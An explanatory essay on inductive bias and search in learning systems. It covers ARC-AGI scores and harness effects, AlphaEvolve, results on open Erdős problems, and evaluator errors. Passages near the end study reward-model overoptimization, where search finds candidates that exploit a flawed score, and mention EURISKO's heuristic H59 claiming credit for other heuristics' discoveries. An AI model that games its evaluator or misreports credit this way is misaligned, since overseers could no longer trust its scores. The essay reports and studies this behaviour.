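The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 775 megabytes. By one estimate, natural selection preserves only about 8 percent of it, or some 64 megabytes. A brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each connects to a thousand others, and identifying each target neuron takes 36 bits, a full wiring list takes about 390 terabytes, half a million times what the genome can hold.

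Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, discussed the *genomic bottleneck* in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). The genes of a worm with 302 neurons could specify all its wiring, but human genes can't, so they must hold rules for growing the wiring. Zador still thought that most animal behavior is innate, since many animals can walk or hunt soon after birth. In his view, learning in artificial networks corresponds to both evolution and learning within a lifetime.

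Koulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tried the idea on artificial networks by using a small network to generate the weights of a large one. The large network did well on its task before any training of its own, even when the small one was hundreds of times smaller or more. On harder problems, the compression also helped the large network learn related tasks. Short rules can therefore specify a useful starting point, at least for tasks on the scale of sorting images.

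A child inherits a culture as well as a genome. Other people have already chosen the words, the toys and the lessons, and that part of the prior never passes through the genes. This is a better objection than the common one that a genome means nothing without a cell to read it. The cell's machinery does carry information, but much of it is the same in all animals, and there would have to be an enormous amount of it to change the conclusion.

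The argument gives someone building a learner reason for optimism about the size of the starting program, but almost no information about how hard it would be to find. Sixty-four megabytes is about 1.6 million lines of code at 40 characters a line, which is large but not unusual for a program. Levin search would need millions of years to find a program of only 60 bits. Evolution could find much larger programs because half-finished designs also had to survive, which let it keep partial successes, but it still took hundreds of millions of years.

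### Counting the bias a task needs

The genome gives an upper limit for one learner. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023), by Akhilan Boopathy and colleagues at MIT, instead asks how many bits of bias a task demands from any learner. Take all hypotheses that fit the training data, and find the share of them that also do well on new cases:

bits required = −log₂ P(test error ≤ ε | training error = 0)

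In the problem with three yes-or-no inputs, sixteen functions still fit after four labels. If the learner has to get all four unseen cases right, only one of the sixteen is acceptable, so it needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits of bias. If it can make one mistake, five are acceptable, and it needs only about 1.7 bits. A fifth label leaves eight functions, so getting every remaining case right takes 3 bits of bias instead of 4, which means one bit of data has replaced one bit of bias.

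Realistic tasks have infinitely many hypotheses, so the method needs further assumptions, which Boopathy (2023) explained in a talk. If the hypotheses include every curve through the data points, even those that jump to a different value at a single point, every problem requires infinite bias. The method therefore allows only curves built from waves up to some maximum frequency. It also assumes that a hypothesis that is right on a training case is nearly right on similar cases. These assumptions give an upper limit on the bits of inductive bias a task requires. The limit falls when the learner may make more errors and rises when the test cases lie further from the training cases.

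The number of waves grows roughly as M^m, where m is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. With M = 10, there are about a hundred waves for two dimensions and 10^30 for thirty. Doubling the detail in two dimensions only quadruples the count, while each added dimension multiplies it by ten. An audience member objected that this was the old curse of dimensionality, and Boopathy agreed.

The resulting order of tasks makes sense. Classifying handwritten digits needs less bias than classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which needs less than classifying ImageNet. Games in which the player sees everything need less bias than games with hidden information. Learning new categories from a few simple images needs more bias than classifying complex images with plenty of examples.

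An image network with a billion 32-bit weights takes 3.2 × 10^10 bits to write down in full, including everything it learned from data, and such networks do well on ImageNet. So picking out a good hypothesis can't take anything like 10^30 bits. The larger figure depends on the choice of language: it comes from describing hypotheses as sums of waves, most of which no sensible learner would consider. The measure seems useful for ranking tasks under a common description, but not for estimating how much knowledge an engineer must supply.

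### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, a researcher then at Google, put bias into the definition of intelligence itself in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that developers can buy skill at any one task, either with built-in knowledge or with unlimited training data. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out the weights, his formula averages over many tasks

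skill reached × difficulty of generalizing / (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. A chess program with a complete table of best moves would have great skill, but its priors would contain the whole solution, so it would get no credit for generalizing. Chollet defined these terms using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Under his definition of intelligence, a learner with free access to data could do everything well and still count as rather unintelligent because it used so much experience.

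The *ARC-AGI* tests are a practical substitute. They are designed to hold priors constant by using only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea that things can have goals. They keep experience small by changing the rule with every task. In ARC-AGI-1, a task shows two to six pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which tightly limited computing power, scored 24 percent.

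ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared and capped at 1. The human count comes from the second best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores one percent for the level. Thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. At launch, people had solved all 135 games, and every leading model scored below one percent.

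That did not last. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the foundation that runs the tests, gave that model 30.2 percent in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for autumn 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
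| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

In the last two rows, both models do well on the grid puzzles but fail almost completely at the games, so inferring a rule from given examples is not enough when the solver has to collect the examples itself.

The older tests also show how built-in structure can help. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter transformer with no training on internet text. Its designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and added altered copies of the training puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single chip. The company reports about 76 percent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so the design lost most of its advantage when the rules became harder.

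### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for one model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the model the game, stores its history and passes on its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, the model relies on visible notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories so they fit in the context window.

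| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. On the games Astra solved in both, the second harness was also 3.66 times as fast and used about half as many tokens.

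OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized its history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support it.

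The harness is structure that people supplied, but it gave Astra only memory of its own reasoning, without knowledge of the games. Such memory is about as general as structure gets, and the human players had it too. A harness with knowledge of the games would have given Astra the answer. With a harness made by hand for a familiar game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's launch report. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

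It is less clear how much the model contributed to the final score. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent, so memory alone did not solve the games. But Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. If that claim is independently confirmed, much of the apparent difference between models in the Standard harness came from memory and tools.

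Neither of Astra's scores measures the priors in Chollet's formula. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and ARC Prize admits it had expected people to keep their lead here. This counts experience within the game and leaves out everything before it. Astra appeared about six months after the format became public, and its developers could have trained it on similar games. There is some evidence of this kind about Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 gained much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a game that combined rules in an unusual way, it even did worse. That would fit training on similar puzzles, though it doesn't prove it. (The human players had also seen games before.)

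Astra's notes have since become evidence in the dispute over built-in structure. Astra kept track of the games in a terse, algebra-like notation, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for one maze game to find paths, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. Sutton's supporters can also cite the notes, because Astra seems to have worked out the notation while playing. OpenAI has published too little about the system for outsiders to tell how much of this ability its designers built in. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about that because its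 games have fixed rules and goals.

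## What search costs and what guides it

Wherever a learner's bias comes from, it affects a search through the hit rate. If each candidate has a chance p of being good and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try succeeds with probability p, a learner needs about 2.3/p tries to be 90 percent sure of at least one success. About one in 500 of EURISKO's circuit designs was interesting, and at that rate a learner would need about 1,150 tries. At a rate of one in a million, it would need 2.3 million. If each try took five minutes, like the training runs in Karpathy's *autoresearch*, the first search would take four days and the second 22 years.

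The formula assumes that p is the same on every try. If the proposer can't produce the right candidate, p is zero and more tries don't help. Suppose a proposer has a 10 percent chance per try of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. One try at each problem solves 5 percent of the set on average, and more tries can raise this to at most 50 percent.

The price of a try matters as much as the number. If a candidate costs g to generate and e to evaluate, a success costs (g + e)/p on average. As a made-up example, compare free random edits that help once in a million tries with a language model's edits, which cost one cent each and help once in a hundred:

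| Price of one test | Cost per success, random edits | Cost per success, model's edits |
|---|---|---|
| a millionth of a cent | 1 cent | $1 |
| a thousandth of a cent | $10 | $1 |
| $1 | $1 million | $101 |

A good proposer is worth most when tests are expensive. When they cost almost nothing, brute force can still win.

Search also takes far fewer tries if the evaluator rewards partial progress. Suppose a good program is fifteen edits away and each guess at an edit has a one in a hundred chance of being right. If the score rises after every correct edit, the search takes about 1,500 tries. If the score rises only when all fifteen are in place, it takes about 10^30. Levin search falls into the second case because its check only accepts or rejects a finished program.

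### How a language model raises the hit rate

Older genetic programming relied on mutation rules that people wrote by hand, such as swapping one instruction for another. Most of the resulting programs were useless. A language model instead writes an edit one token at a time, and its training makes some tokens far more likely than others in a given piece of code. Suppose a useful edit is 20 tokens long and each token has 100 possible values. Choosing tokens at random would produce the edit about once in 10^40 tries. A model that gives each correct token an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, would produce it about once in 87 tries.

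How much the model helps depends on whether the useful edit resembles code people have written. If the model gives each correct token only a 10 percent chance, a 20-token edit comes up on average once in 10^20 tries.

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, was an early success for this method. One of its tasks was to find the largest *cap set*, a set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The researchers wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changed only the short function that assigns the priorities. It repeatedly gave a language model some of the better functions found so far, had it write a new one, and scored that function by the size of the cap set it produced. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous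 record of 496.

### AlphaEvolve step by step

Google DeepMind's successor, *AlphaEvolve*, uses the same basic idea on much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The first version can be very crude.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its archive, along with several other good programs as inspiration.
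3. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of lines to find in the parent and lines to replace them with.
5. AlphaEvolve tests the new program on easy cases first, and goes on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
6. It stores the program and its scores in the archive, then returns to step 2.

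AlphaEvolve's archive keeps weaker programs that may prove useful later, whereas the simplest keep-or-discard loop throws away any edit that lowers the score now. It combines two older methods. One saves the best program of each of many kinds, such as the best short one and the best long one. The other keeps several populations that develop mostly apart, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search.

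Novikov and colleagues' own comparison shows how much had changed in two years:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, 10 to 20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time for one evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerators |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a larger model | no benefit | better results |

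With thousands of samples instead of millions, AlphaEvolve can afford to spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single candidate.

People still chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and starting programs, and decided whether AlphaEvolve should evolve a solution directly or a program that searches for one. Mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it set records, and advised on how to formulate them. For some matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

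Setting up a problem took little time when it was already precise. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that setup usually took at most a few hours for a mathematical problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Defining a good result can evidently take far longer than running the search.

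### Records matched, beaten and missed

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries using 48 multiplications of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels gives 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. Methods with fewer than 49 existed before AlphaEvolve's, but nobody could apply them recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method works recursively, so for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices it takes about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

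Fifteen successive mutations produced the program that found this method. They changed how it chose its starting values, added random noise and pushed its answers toward whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and scored both the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. A program could therefore improve its score before it set any record, and this partial credit makes a fifteen-step search practical.

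Altogether, AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. The table shows three of these improvements and two sizes for which it only matched the record:

| Matrices | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases, beat it in about 20 percent, and fell short in the remaining 5 percent or so. Many of the constructions it matched may have been impossible to beat. The improvements were mostly small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres around a central one, all touching it, which is one more than the previous record. On a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, it lowered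 a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

Small improvements can be valuable in engineering. Google's data centers have to decide which machine should run each new job. If the job needs a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, AlphaEvolve's rule gives that machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and picks the machine with the highest score. The last two terms favor machines where c and m are about equal, so that the job doesn't use up one resource and leave the other stranded. AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator, and the engineers tested it on recent workloads that it had not seen. In use, it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Another AlphaEvolve rule sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. A third result, a simplification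 of a chip circuit, was less impressive, since Google's other design software also found it.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others. The researchers say that more traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. AlphaEvolve worked best when small changes to a candidate produced small changes in the candidate's score.

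In the study's usual setup, each evolved program is a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of quick tests, so the search combines the advantages of both rows of the cost table where tests are quick. AlphaEvolve tended to select methods that make large improvements from a poor start early in a run, and methods for fine-tuning later.

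Searching among programs, rather than among solutions directly, can also be a useful bias. Suppose we want to connect 50 points with as many links as possible, without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. There are 2^1,225 ways to place the links, and a search that adds or removes one at a time can easily get stuck. But the best arrangement, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is so regular that a short program can draw it, while many of the messy arrangements where a search gets stuck have no short program. Such a program may also work for other sizes of the problem. For one problem about sets of points in finite grids, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

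### What happens without the model or the evolution

Novikov and colleagues tested how much each part of AlphaEvolve contributes by removing the parts one at a time. In the version without evolution, the language model always received the original program, so it could never build on earlier successes. Other versions used only a small model, left the background out of the prompt, or allowed changes to one function instead of the whole file. All of them did clearly worse on matrix multiplication. On the sphere problem, the researchers tested only removing evolution and removing background, and each made the results worse.

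These results suggest that selection and a good proposer both matter, but they come from two problems with three runs per setting. No version replaced the language model with random edits, so the results don't measure how much of the hit rate comes from using a language model.

A more capable model isn't always worth its higher price. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but reached the same result for roughly a tenth of the money. Beating the published record this way cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Adding a cheap model sometimes worked better than using expensive models alone, perhaps because its different suggestions made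 up for their lower quality.

Outsiders can now test these claims more easily. When Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed AlphaEvolve, nobody outside Google could use it. Google released it to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open version, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with equal budgets. The method therefore doesn't depend on anything secret at Google, though the comparison with AlphaEvolve did not use equal budgets.

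### Sixty-eight open problems

Announcements of mathematical discoveries by AI usually leave out failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had generated for ten open problems. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* puts the cost of generating all ten at about $2,000. But OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many. For earlier models, a database of attempts at problems posed by Erdős showed success rates of 1 to 2 percent, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

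Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, designed a test in which every failure counts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a leading journal. An AI system had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without help, within limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access.

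GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved the same two again in every later attempt, which makes luck a less likely explanation for such a small difference.

At $300 an attempt and a 3 percent success rate, a solution costs about $10,000. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so counting only successes would understate the cost of a solution by a factor of more than forty.

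Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Altogether, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost of all attempts at over $220,000 and the cost of the original run at roughly $20,000. The $20,000 appears to be the planned budget, which Epoch AI based on an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high. Failed attempts cost about $560 each, which brings the original run to about $37,000. Including the $405 disproof of problem 1, which was over budget and didn't count toward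 the score, that run solved three problems at about $12,000 each. The later attempts solved only two more, at about $90,000 each.

We would expect this if the success rate varies greatly between problems. The five solved problems account for 20 attempts, 14 of them successful. Another 56 problems had 172 completed attempts and no success. If every problem had been equally hard, the 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen. Repeated attempts quickly solve the problems that a model can solve fairly reliably, and then most of the money goes to problems where its chance is low or zero.

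A few failures are weak evidence about any one problem, though. A model with a one-in-three chance per attempt fails three times in a row about 30 percent of the time. Lean also makes success harder, because the model may have to rebuild standard results that Lean's library lacks. For an earlier OpenAI result on distances between points, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

Many of the remaining problems turned out to be solvable. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The release doesn't change Astra's score because it didn't follow the test's rules. But the solutions show that a failed search, even an expensive one, can reflect the limits of one model and setup rather than the difficulty of the problem.

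### Do these systems only recombine known ideas?

A common objection is that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. The crudest version, that they look up answers, has been true at least once. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao warns that a problem may count as open only because nobody has noticed a published solution, or because nobody has seriously tried to find one. Bloom's selection reduces both risks, since mathematicians had given most of his problems a great deal of attention.

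A more serious version of the objection is that the solutions are new but their ingredients are not. This is often true, but it is also true of much human mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

Astra's proof for problem 548, which had been open since 1962, is a good example. A graph is a set of points with links between some pairs, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every possible tree with k points, as long as n is at least k. Astra's proof counts the ways to put the n points in order and pick a point linked to the first. If the graph has m links, there are 2m · (n − 1)! ways. If the graph is missing some tree with k points, an inductive argument shows that there are at most (k − 2)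 · n! ways, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more links than that must therefore contain every tree with k points.

Counting something in two ways is a very old idea, and the proof is short. But generations of mathematicians missed the proof, and Astra found it in only one of three attempts. If there are a thousand known techniques and a proof needs three of them, there are about 166 million possible combinations, not counting the different ways to apply them. Calling a proof a recombination of known techniques therefore explains little about how a system found the right combination.

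Some combinations also reveal new connections between subjects. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved Erdős problem 1196 in about 80 minutes with a technique from the theory of random processes. Tao thought the solution revealed a previously undescribed link between that theory and the study of how whole numbers factor into primes, and that this link could matter well beyond the problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

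The objection is stronger as a claim about hit rates. A model trained on existing mathematics should find proofs built from familiar techniques much more often than proofs that need a new concept. We can't tell from the Erdős results how large this difference is, because the unsolved problems might need new concepts or just longer combinations of old ones, and experts are still working out how original the solutions to the others are.

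Finding a good problem may be harder still. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, working out what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them. AlphaEvolve and Astra started from questions that people had already made precise. An unrestricted learner would also have to search for questions, and it couldn't use a proof checker to determine which ones are worth asking.

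## How evaluation separates real from apparent improvement

A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, but most evaluators make mistakes. When good changes are rare, even an evaluator with a low error rate can accept more useless changes than good ones. Suppose 1 percent of a learner's proposed changes are real improvements, and its evaluator accepts 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are real improvements, and the evaluator accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 accepted changes, about 15 percent, are real improvements.

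In general, the share of accepted changes that are real is

p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the hit rate, s is the share of real improvements that the evaluator accepts, and f is the share of the rest that it accepts. With the same evaluator, the result is 67 percent at a hit rate of 10 percent, but under 2 percent at a hit rate of 0.1 percent. Real improvements usually get rarer once a learner has found the easy ones, so an evaluator that was good enough at the start may not stay good enough. For 90 percent of accepted changes to be real at a hit rate of 1 percent, f would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 1,000.

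The damage depends on what the false improvements do. If they have no effect, the learner in the example still gains 90 real improvements, along with some useless changes. But if each real improvement adds one point and each false one subtracts more than 0.18 points on average, the learner gets worse overall, even though every change passed the test.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two tests' errors are independent, 81 real and about 25 false changes pass both, which raises the real share to 77 percent. The second test adds no protection against a flaw that both fail to detect.

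### Selecting harder on a noisy score

Many learners keep the candidate with the highest score instead of everything above a threshold. Suppose the true quality of candidates varies with a standard deviation of one point, and the score adds a random error of the same size. The top scorer then probably owes its position to both quality and luck. Among 100 candidates, it scores about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that lead reflects higher quality. Testing the winner again on fresh data shows how much of the lead was luck, and a larger test reduces the random error.

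A larger test doesn't help against a systematic flaw, which gives certain candidates a high score every time. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits such a flaw. It outscores every honest candidate but is only of average quality, which counts as zero here:

| Candidates tried | Chance that an exploit wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 |
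| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

More search first finds better honest candidates and then finds the exploit. Nothing in the example tries to cheat. (EURISKO's heuristic H59, which claimed credit for other heuristics' discoveries, rose to the top in the same way.)

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a rise and fall of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A *reward model* is a network that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which ones people prefer. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores, which served as the proxy.

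They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers' distribution has moved from the original one. When they picked the best of n answers, the true reward closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back at zero at twice that distance. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises d only from 1.9 to 2.9. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d, and it can push d much further.

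In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues extend this result to every learned proxy. This is plausible, but a single artificial experiment cannot establish it. The large reward model itself only imitated human preferences. A further problem arises when a model assigns its own rewards in training, because the same mistakes can affect both its answers and the scores it gives them.

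### When a model can judge its own answers

A model can still be a useful judge of its own work, because checking is often easier than producing. The *generation-verification gap* is the amount by which a system judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it by having a model answer each question many times, score its own answers and keep the ones it rated highest. The gap is

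accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and keeps 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. With the model's accuracy as the hit rate, the formula above gives 75 percent of kept answers right, so the gap is 15 points. A model that keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero, however accurate it is.

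Song and colleagues found that one version of the gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used in pretraining. But the method of checking mattered a great deal. This table shows the gaps of several Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics problems, as a percentage of the room each model had for improvement:

| Model size (parameters) | Direct verdict | Verdict after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
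| 0.5 billion | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| 7 billion | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 14 billion | −6.1 | 1.8 |
| 72 billion | 4.6 | 3.4 |

A negative gap means the answers a model selected were worse than its average answer. Reasoning before judging made the judgments steadier, though not always better. There was almost no gap on factual questions, which makes sense because a model that hasn't learned the date of a battle has little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

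These models are now old, and later work has improved the judging. In 2025, Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many weak judges in a system called *Weaver*, which weights each by its estimated reliability. Choosing among answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached an average accuracy of 87.7 percent, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model. (They use "generation-verification gap" for something else, the shortfall when a model produces a right answer but the judge fails to pick it.)

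When models judge their own work without outside information, their revisions soon add less that is new. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes *The Mirror Loop*, a study in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 percent, and a single outside check in the third round raised it again. This measures how much the text changed, not how much it improved.

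### A candidate that is good only if rejected

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no evaluator that always finishes can accept every true improvement and nothing else, even if it has unlimited knowledge of programming and no limit on how long it can take.

Their proof needs only a very simple true objective. A program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1, and 0 otherwise. Let the current program p print 0. The candidate q contains a copy of the evaluator and works as follows:

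1. Run the evaluator on the question of whether q should replace p.
2. If the verdict is "accept", print 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", print 1.

If the evaluator accepts q, q prints 0 and is no better than p, so the evaluator has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If it rejects q, q prints 1 and is better than p, so the evaluator has rejected a real improvement. The only difficult step is making q refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

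The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. It also applies to an evaluator that flips coins. If such an evaluator were wrong at most a third of the time on every question, a program could work through every possible sequence of flips, take the majority verdict and always be right, which the theorem rules out. q still exists if the evaluator's code is kept secret, although it is hard to write.

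Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the evaluator. They also prove that no program can do the easier task of always finding one improvement in a list of proposals that contains any.

The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it first appears, because it rules out only an evaluator guaranteed both to reject every bad change and to accept every good one. Either guarantee is trivial alone, since an evaluator can meet the first by rejecting everything or the second by accepting everything. A learner can still improve if it misses many good changes but finds enough others, so a cautious evaluator may be all it needs. For example, an evaluator that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many real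 ones, but it makes no false acceptances if its proof system is sound.

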